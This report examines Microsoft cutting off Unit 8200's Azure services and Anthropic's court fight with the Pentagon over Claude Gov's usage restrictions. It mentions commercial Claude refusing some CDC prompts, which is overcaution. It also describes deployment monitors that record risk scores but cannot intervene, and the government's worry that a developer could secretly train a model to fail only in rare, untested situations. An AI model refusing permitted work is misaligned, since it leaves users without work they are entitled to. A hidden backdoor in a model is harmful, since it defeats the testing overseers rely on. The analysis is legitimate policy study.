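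Microsoft said it had worked with Unit 8200 on cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting, and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians. The leaked documents make that denial hard to accept for the company as a whole. According to them, the unit had told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70 percent of its data to Azure, including top secret material. One intelligence source said executives at the Israeli subsidiary knew the unit had run out of space for audio files and could easily have guessed the rest. Headquarters may still have known less than its staff in Israel.

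The Israeli military first said that it worked with companies under legally supervised agreements and followed international law. After publication, it denied that Microsoft was working, or had ever worked, with it to store or process data. Microsoft's findings soon made that denial hard to defend.

### What the investigators could examine

Microsoft announced a second review on 15 August and gave it to the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had used Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and that no one had opened the ministry's files.

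A cloud company can learn a good deal from its own records because it measures what customers use in order to bill them. The investigators found evidence that the ministry stored data in the Netherlands and used AI services, which matched parts of the Guardian's story. But billing records couldn't show whether 11,500 terabytes of data were phone calls, drone video or payroll backups. Only someone who had seen the files, or worked with people who had, could tell. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting because some of its sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented the company from getting.

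Microsoft always knew who the customer was, but it did not know what the customer was doing. In February 2024, by contrast, Microsoft had helped by identifying the hackers behind ChatGPT accounts.

Microsoft presented the limit as a promise to its customers. There may have been a technical barrier too, since some cloud customers encrypt their files with keys that the host doesn't hold, but Microsoft has not disclosed whether Unit 8200 did this. The promise also protects other Azure customers, such as hospitals and newspapers. If Microsoft opened customers' files whenever somebody accused them of wrongdoing, governments would soon ask it to open more. But The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out that, because of the limit, the investigation never established what data the military had stored or how it had used that data.

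Microsoft acted without that proof. In his September memo, Smith wrote only that the investigators had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability* reproduces a later, blunter Microsoft statement that described some of the ministry's use as a violation of the terms of service. Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been legitimate, but has not published any answer from the ministry.

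### Who noticed

Microsoft does not say in any of its statements that an automated safeguard found the problem. A request to translate a phone call would probably not have set off Microsoft's filters for AI prompts, and stored audio files would not pass through those filters.

Journalists made the discovery with help from people inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. In May 2025 a Microsoft engineer protested by interrupting Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference. In August, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026), workers, former employees and activists set up an encampment at its headquarters in Redmond. In July, 60 investors holding $80 million in shares had asked Microsoft to re-examine how it monitors customers who misuse AI. Their stake was tiny, so the request probably mattered more as publicity than as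 a financial threat.

Employees had complained before the May review, which cleared the ministry, so the protests cannot explain why Microsoft later changed its mind about the facts. Between May and September, the Guardian and its partners published specific claims about a named unit, the type of file and the country where Microsoft stored it. Microsoft could check some of these claims against its billing records.

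The May reviewers had relied heavily on interviews. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the think tank Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), argues that they cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed employees told them the least. In IHRB's reading, some engineers apparently knew that the data included raw intelligence, and staff in Israel, some of them veterans of Unit 8200, seemed to understand its military purpose. Microsoft has not publicly accused any employee of hiding information.

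### What Microsoft disabled

Smith wrote that Microsoft had disabled certain defence ministry subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but he did not name the unit or the specific services. The ministry kept much of its access to Microsoft's services, and Smith wrote that the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

| Service | After September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Specified Azure storage used by the unit | Disabled |
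| Specified AI services used by the unit | Disabled, but Microsoft has not named them |
| Other Azure cloud and AI services for the ministry, including translation | Continued |
| Software and professional services | Continued |
| Cybersecurity work | Continued |

It is unclear whether the unit lost access to OpenAI's models. Other parts of the military could still buy AI services from Microsoft, and Microsoft has not explained how it would notice if one of them used those services on Unit 8200's behalf.

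According to Madhyamam's *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide*, the news site Middle East Eye found a wider software licensing agreement, worth about $125 million, in the Israeli finance ministry's annual budget report. The defence ministry signed it in 2024, and it runs until 2027. The records do not specify which products it covers or which units use them, so it is unclear from them how much of the military's work depends on Microsoft.

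Critics welcomed the decision but wanted Microsoft to go further. Amnesty International noted that Microsoft still supplied the ministry with products for security and military purposes. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) describes a letter in which Amnesty, Human Rights Watch, Access Now and other groups asked Microsoft to suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. Microsoft's narrower decision fits its evidence, which concerned particular subscriptions. But the groups have a point, because Microsoft can't see what the ministry's other units store either, and no newspaper has published an equally detailed account of how those units use Azure.

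### Where the recordings went

Unit 8200 may have lost very little data. JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* cites a Guardian report that the unit quickly moved its archive out of the Netherlands after the August story, reportedly to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon Web Services nor the Israeli military responded to questions about the move. The technician in Italy instead claimed that Microsoft had moved the archive to its own data centre in Israel before announcing the second review. Microsoft has confirmed neither account, and its final report mentions only public reporting that the ministry "apparently planned" to transfer the data to a competitor.

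Fifty days passed between the first story and Smith's announcement. Microsoft had the archive on its own servers, whereas a hacker banned by Anthropic usually already has the stolen files on their own computers. Microsoft might therefore have been able to freeze the archive, although the contract or the law may have ruled that out. A faster suspension would have meant acting against a defence ministry before anyone had checked the allegations.

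Unit 8200 also had other options. One source told +972 Magazine that moving the data to Azure had cost significantly more than buying servers would have, though other sources said the archive was too big for the military's servers alone. Losing Microsoft probably cost the unit money, slowed its work and left it without some AI tools, but there is no evidence that it stopped recording calls.

### Microsoft's office in Israel

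In May 2026 the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, was leaving after an internal investigation. Several managers who dealt with government customers also reportedly left, and Microsoft temporarily put its French office in charge. Investigators examined whether the Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about what the defence ministry was doing. According to The Decoder, the Guardian reported that they also examined whether some employees felt divided loyalties between the company and the military.

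Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published on 4 June 2026, does not mention these departures. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft promised five improvements:

- stricter checks before it signs national security contracts;
- a review of how it manages employees' security clearances in certain foreign markets;
- regular reviews of its rules on acceptable use as circumstances change;
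- clearer guidance for staff on those rules;
- a channel, which can be anonymous, for employees who suspect misuse.

The clearances matter because an employee cleared by a foreign military may know exactly what a system is for but be forbidden to tell headquarters. The reporting channel could help in a case like this one, where some engineers apparently knew about the intelligence data. None of the five measures gives Microsoft a new way to detect what a customer stores, so it will still depend on people speaking up.

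The campaign group No Azure for Apartheid called the investigation a sham (HG, 2026, *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft ‘sham’ investigation*, on the campaigning site The Canary). The missing evidence about content supports part of that complaint. But a sham investigation would be unlikely to end with Microsoft disabling a customer's services and Microsoft's top manager in Israel leaving.

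In Israel, Microsoft faced the opposite complaint. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) described the decision as unilateral and reported that Microsoft's local image was at a low when Amsterdam took over that August. Government ministries were moving to Amazon and Google, and the finance ministry had decided to replace Microsoft Office with Google's equivalent. Some of this would have happened anyway, because Microsoft had lost the tender for Nimbus, the government's main cloud programme, to Amazon and Google well before the dispute.

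The defence ministry did not break with Microsoft. In May 2026, JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* cited a Globes prediction that the ministry would try to renew important contracts later that year, probably on a smaller scale.

### An ally's military cut off

Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud* (2025) called this the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the Gaza war began. The case is the strongest known counterexample to the idea that companies cut off hostile governments but never an allied military. Microsoft knew that its customer was the defence ministry of a close American ally, and it acted during a war. According to the leaked documents, it had expected the work with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. It announced no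 court order or instruction from Washington, and cited only its own terms of service.

Israeli officials had worried years earlier about losing cloud services, but they expected the threat to come from the courts. In 2022 the justice ministry warned that French and German laws requiring companies to check for human rights violations could lead to orders restricting services to Israel. After the September decision, Lawfare, a publication on national security law, wrote that private companies as well as governments now had "kill switches" that could limit state surveillance. *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (Bet Levi, 2025), an article in the newspaper Israel Hayom, reported that the move raised questions about the army's dependence on American technology companies.

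Microsoft's power to cut off service depended on its arrangement with Israel's Ministry of Defense. Microsoft described the relationship as a standard commercial one, under the same acceptable use rules as any other customer, and the ministry's data was on Microsoft's servers. A government that negotiates different terms can remove that power, so the case is a narrower precedent than the term "kill switch" suggests.

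Israel may already have done so with other suppliers. Great Reporter's *The Cloud Behind the Genocide* (2026), which is sharply critical of the companies, reports that documents on Nimbus describe provisions intended to prevent Amazon and Google from withdrawing services even if Israel's use breaches their ordinary terms. It also cites documents showing that a military software department told Amazon it planned to upload photographs for facial recognition, then uploaded 3.5 million to Amazon's cloud in early 2024. If this account of the contract is right, Amazon could know more about such a project than Microsoft knew about Unit 8200's archive and still have no contractual right to stop it.

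## Claude at the Pentagon

A government can also remove a supplier's limits by refusing any contract that contains them, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic. From autumn 2025 it pressed the company to allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, and in early 2026 the government barred it from defence work. Anthropic sued, and the court papers describe a dedicated deployment in more detail than developers or militaries normally publish.

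The fullest account comes from Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. Her description of the technology relies mainly on declarations by Anthropic's staff, which the government did not dispute.

### Claude Gov

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon adopted Claude Gov, a group of models that Anthropic tailored for national security customers. Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and military staff use it through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

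| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic trains a version for national security work |
| Monitoring | Safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene | A monitor records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene |
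| Usage policy | Anthropic's general rules | Fewer restrictions, with two remaining prohibitions |

Judge Lin did not specify who can read the risk scores. If Pentagon staff can, the scores might help them catch an employee who misuses the system. But Anthropic would not learn from the scores that a whole office was breaking the contract on its superiors' orders.

By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's platforms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive hacking and some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without a human decision. The companies that run the platforms agreed to this policy, so Anthropic depended on both them and the Pentagon to follow it.

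An analyst could give Claude Gov a list of calls between a million phones, identified only by serial numbers, and ask which phones are in regular contact. If the phones belong to people abroad, this is probably permitted intelligence work. If they belong to Americans, it may be the mass surveillance that the policy prohibits. The prompt is the same in both cases, so the model can't distinguish them. Anthropic could find out only by asking the Pentagon where the records came from, and it would not know it had a reason to ask.

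The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had the opposite problem in 2025, when commercial Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Government lawyers later repeatedly cited these refusals as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Judge Lin found no indication that the CDC suspected malice or disliked Anthropic's fix.

The Pentagon did not treat the two prohibitions as a security problem while they were in force. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

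### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which would have let the Pentagon and its contractors and subcontractors use Claude for anything the law permits. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* dates the demand to September 2025, based on Anthropic's court papers.

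Anthropic kept its prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare because it did not think Claude was reliable enough. On surveillance, it argued that lawmakers had written the existing rules before AI changed what was possible. An agency may lawfully hold scattered records on millions of people, far more than its staff could read, but a model could read and combine them all. An "all lawful uses" clause would leave Americans with only the protection of those older laws.

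Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 2025 to March 2026. Judge Lin described the exchange as respectful. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to either prohibition. Michael later cited this as evidence that Anthropic wanted "an approval role" in military operations. A commander would have had to wait for the company's answer, but only for the two prohibited uses. The calls would also have given Anthropic some warning of what the military planned to do with Claude, but only if the Pentagon made them.

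On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic was now resisting a rule that applied to all suppliers, and an exception for Anthropic would have given the others a reason to ask for one too.

That month Claude's role in a military operation overseas also caused friction between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). An Anthropic executive had questioned this use of Claude when talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, and Michael took the question as a sign that the company might interfere. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's competence.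 Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems.

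Hegseth said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The 1950 law lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the label would have meant that Claude was too dangerous to use, and using the act would have meant that the Pentagon could not do without it.

On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to accept the clause, though he wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

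### The ban

On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, but required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Within hours, its rival OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

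In early March the Pentagon formalized the designation under two laws. One, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the defense secretary exclude suppliers from national security systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers federal technology purchases more broadly. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its branches to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the Pentagon.

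Other agencies had already acted on the President's order. The Treasury and the State Department cut ties with Anthropic, and the office that runs the federal workforce blocked access to Claude the same day. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

The Pentagon kept negotiating after Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close". This is hard to reconcile with the four-page memo Michael wrote on 2 March, in which he called Anthropic hostile and its risk to national security unacceptable.

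### No kill switch

Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if the company felt that somebody had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. They said that Anthropic cannot access a model once it is installed, and that the model does not change by itself or learn from the Pentagon's use. When the Pentagon and the cloud companies test a new version, they give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

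The Pentagon then narrowed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, his new declaration left out the shut-off claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were telling Judge Lin that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". In the Washington case, too, Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had "abandoned" part of its reasoning, according to MLex's *US DoD pivot undermines supply chain risk designation, Anthropic says*.

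Anthropic had an interest in denying that it had a kill switch, but the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems and could have contradicted a false denial. The Pentagon also audited its Anthropic software for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any. This is strong evidence that Anthropic had no kill switch for these systems.

The defence was awkward for Anthropic because it had promised to hold its red lines. To show that it was not a danger to the military, the company had to prove that it could neither see nor stop violations of those lines.

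The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might "poison" a future version by secretly training it to misbehave. This is technically possible, and tests might miss it if the model were trained to fail only in a rare situation that the testers didn't think to check. Judge Lin accepted that AI models are opaque but said the same risk applies to other companies' models. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new version, so it could keep using the old one if it distrusted the update.

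### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the designation under the 2010 law, along with the announcements by Trump and Hegseth, before Judge Lin in California. It challenged the designation under the 2018 law in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
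| Who can pose a supply chain risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts? | Sabotage or subversion, which she took to mean covert acts | Also "otherwise manipulating" a product, whatever the motive |
| Was there evidence of a risk? | No articulable basis to expect sabotage | "Ample support", including trained restrictions and earlier refusals |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term |
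| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No, it had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, the Pentagon notified it promptly and let it contest the decision |

Judge Lin held that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Congress passed the 2010 law to deal with hidden threats such as malicious code. The Pentagon also skipped steps that the law and its own regulations required. Hegseth told Congress that milder measures were unavailable but did not discuss any. Regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

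Judge Lin also struck down Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, which the government's own lawyers conceded had no basis in law. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She did not require the Pentagon to buy or use Claude, and the Pentagon could still end its contracts lawfully, which Amodei had offered to help with.

In the America First Policy Institute statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a fair reason to choose a different supplier, but it does not explain why Hegseth also tried to stop military contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

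The D.C. Circuit based its ruling on the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, insert malicious functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but in his view the law depends on what a supplier does, whatever its motives. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, the Associated Press reported in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

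Katsas also relied on how Claude had behaved. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority found that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for, and cited the dispute over the overseas operation. Katsas wrote that since Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract through training, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage".

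The argument about future versions is stronger than the one about past refusals. The refusals that Judge Lin described came from the CDC's commercial model, so they are weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic had tailored to military and intelligence work. But Anthropic sincerely believed that autonomous killing was beyond Claude's abilities, and it trained every new version. A military planner could reasonably expect it to train the next one to reflect that belief.

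Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its policy technically, while Katsas found that it could do so through training. The findings apply to different times, since Anthropic trains the model before delivery and has no power over it afterwards. Training is also an imprecise way to enforce a contract. Anthropic could train Claude to refuse to authorise a lethal strike, since the model can recognise such a request, but training it to refuse to analyse American phone records would also make it refuse much of the foreign intelligence work that the contract allows.

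### What counts as manipulation

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk reports that she thought Congress passed the 2018 law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

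Her objection has force because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If such training is manipulation, the definition covers every major developer. The Pentagon must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that milder measures are not reasonably available. But courts usually defer to the government on these judgements, so a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms could not rely on these requirements for much protection.

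The judges had expressed different views when they heard the case in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried about Claude being "unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions fit any large language model, including the models of the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Judge Lin thought it would not have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. The two prohibitions had been in place for two years, and nobody had documented a supply chain concern until the press reported the dispute. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's hostility in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought the refusal itself was enough reason for the Pentagon to act.

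Hegseth's ultimatum partly supports the majority, because he tied the deadline to the contract clause. However, government lawyers told Judge Lin that they feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract said, so signing might not have removed the concern. Judge Lin reviewed the social media posts and the wider boycott, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the formal exclusion from Pentagon work, which is easier to defend as a purchasing decision. But the legal blog Notice & Comment observed that even for this exclusion, the Pentagon used a rarely invoked law when it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

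Anthropic (2026) said in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that it received notice of the exclusion on 4 March but did not get the determination behind it until 19 March. The majority considered any procedural failings harmless because hearing from the company first "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision, as quoted in Anthropic's later petition. Judge Lin took the opposite view of the 2010-law designation. She thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the government's misunderstanding of how Claude works if somebody had asked.

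### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that applies to every government contractor. The company also argues that Hegseth bypassed the law's protections for suppliers, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier due process decisions, and that the judges ignored evidence of retaliation.

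The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to accept, because the ruling could apply to any company that sells the government an AI model with built-in refusals.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins.

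The government had separately appealed Judge Lin's March order, which blocked the ban while she considered the case. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Claude during the phase-out

The Pentagon's 180-day period for removing Claude ended at the start of September, but the Associated Press described the removal as still under way when the D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers told Judge Lin that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. It is therefore unclear whether all military users have lost access, or when the last one did.

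Claude remained installed after the talks failed, while the United States was at war with Iran. The military confirmed using advanced AI tools in the conflict and said that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That does not establish that Claude was among the tools, but it could have been, because Hegseth had required Anthropic to continue its service for up to six months and the installed copies still worked. If the military used Claude against Iran, Anthropic could not have learned of it from its own systems or stopped it. The company would also have had little ground to complain, since its contract prohibited only the two uses and left other uses in the war to the Pentagon.

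The war also affected Anthropic's case. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it heard the challenge. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes the judges weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military technology during an active conflict. The exclusion therefore remained in force while the Pentagon was replacing Claude, and a later victory for Anthropic would not automatically bring those users back.

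### The price of refusing

Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude or switch it off. It could still refuse to sign the clause, decide how to train its models, and decline to supply new ones. It refused to sign, which cost it far more than any account ban. Closing the Emirati operator's account probably cost it almost no revenue.

Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even two billion dollars would be ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. The company prepared this estimate for a lawsuit in which it needed to show harm, but the government offered no competing figure. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the ban. One partner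 with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

The actual loss is probably much smaller, because Judge Lin blocked the wider measures within a month. After the April decision, defence contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and civilian agencies could buy it. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling did not change this. Trade associations nevertheless told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A smaller supplier with fewer commercial customers might have signed.

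Anthropic refused to sign a contract that would have allowed the two uses, but this did not prevent the Pentagon from pursuing them with another company's model, as Hegseth had reminded Amodei. The refusal would have restrained the military much more if no other supplier had been willing to take Anthropic's place.

The threat to withhold new versions is stronger when a developer's next model is much better than its rivals' models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was making available for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later, White House officials held what Anthropic called productive talks with Amodei about using it. Anthropic briefed several agencies and gave government partners access. It also committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers.

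Hegseth's earlier threat suggests how far the Pentagon might go if a developer withheld a model it badly wanted. No court has decided whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to supply an AI model without its safety restrictions, and the government did not need a ruling to get Mythos. Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it in April. The agency is part of the Pentagon, whose other branches were then under orders to remove Anthropic's products.

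## The classified agreements of OpenAI, Google and xAI

When Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on 24 February 2026, xAI had already agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, on classified systems under the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). OpenAI announced its agreement three days after the ultimatum, and Google followed in late April.

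All three companies accepted the principle that Anthropic had rejected. But OpenAI said it had kept ways to enforce limits, including some that Anthropic never had with Claude Gov. If OpenAI is right, a developer can keep some control of its model on a classified network, and Anthropic's lack of control came from how it delivered Claude. The public evidence is a few passages of contract text, the companies' descriptions and press reports based on unnamed sources, and these sometimes conflict.

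### What OpenAI says it kept

OpenAI published its account on 28 February and revised it on 2 March. It ruled out three uses of its technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It described five ways of holding the Pentagon to these limits:

- The models run only in the cloud, so the Pentagon can't install them on equipment in the field, such as a drone.
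- OpenAI runs its own safety systems, including classifiers, and can update them.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the military use the models, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop".
- The contract limits what the Pentagon may do.
- OpenAI can end the agreement if the government violates it.

OpenAI said this arrangement would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". Anthropic could not make that claim about Claude Gov, because it was unable to read the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor produced.

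OpenAI's claim is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, which rested partly on the fear that the company could change Claude during an operation. A developer that runs and updates filters on a military network could similarly block a request that the filters would have allowed the day before. The Pentagon may tolerate this power in a supplier that accepts its terms, or OpenAI may have less power than its statement suggests.

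### Autonomous weapons

The contract text that OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes". It prohibits using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, a condition that OpenAI's own red line does not include.

Few rules limit the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits it. The Pentagon's own directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Astral Codex Ten blog post *All Lawful Use* objects that the directive never defines "appropriate" and that the government has called the term flexible.

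OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes could not loosen the limits. Astral Codex Ten doubts this, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies at will. The published text only partly supports OpenAI. It cites the January 2023 version of the directive in a sentence about testing autonomous systems, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date.

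Keeping the models in the cloud is a firmer barrier. A drone that has to keep working after it loses its data link needs a model on board, and OpenAI doesn't supply one. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send the list to drones that fly themselves. It is unclear from the published text whether that would count as directing the weapons.

### The surveillance amendment

OpenAI's original agreement prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seemed to allow monitoring with some constraints. After a backlash from the public and within the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Michael for stronger wording. Under the new language, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban also covers personal data that the Pentagon buys commercially.

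This closes an important gap, because Warren wrote that the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. The word "intentionally" may create another. Suppose an analyst uploads five million phone locations bought from a data broker and asks which phones met a suspected foreign spy in Ohio. Most of the phones will belong to Americans, but the analyst can say the target is the spy. Warren asked Hegseth whether the agreements allow this kind of incidental surveillance.

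Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on the amendment but not formally signed it. In September an OpenAI spokesperson said the signed agreement reflected all three red lines, but did not quote the clauses.

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. That promise does not appear in the contract language OpenAI quoted. Other parts of the military also analyse intelligence, so the exclusion would not keep intelligence analysis off the system.

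### What the released documents show

In March The Intercept (2026) asked OpenAI for specific contract language and received only links to Altman's earlier statements. It later obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers through a lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted (The Intercept, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026).

A 27 February amendment to OpenAI's contract includes a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. Its existence gives OpenAI's account some support, though outsiders can't tell whether it describes OpenAI overseeing the Pentagon's use or the Pentagon overseeing OpenAI. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence of a difference because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements.

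Another clause provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. They could learn a great deal there about how the military uses the models, but their job in the visible text is to help government staff use the system, which is different from policing that use.

In one released version of OpenAI's contract, the Pentagon also asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded contract with the same version number as the released one. OpenAI says the released text was an early Pentagon draft, that it rejected the clause, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it.

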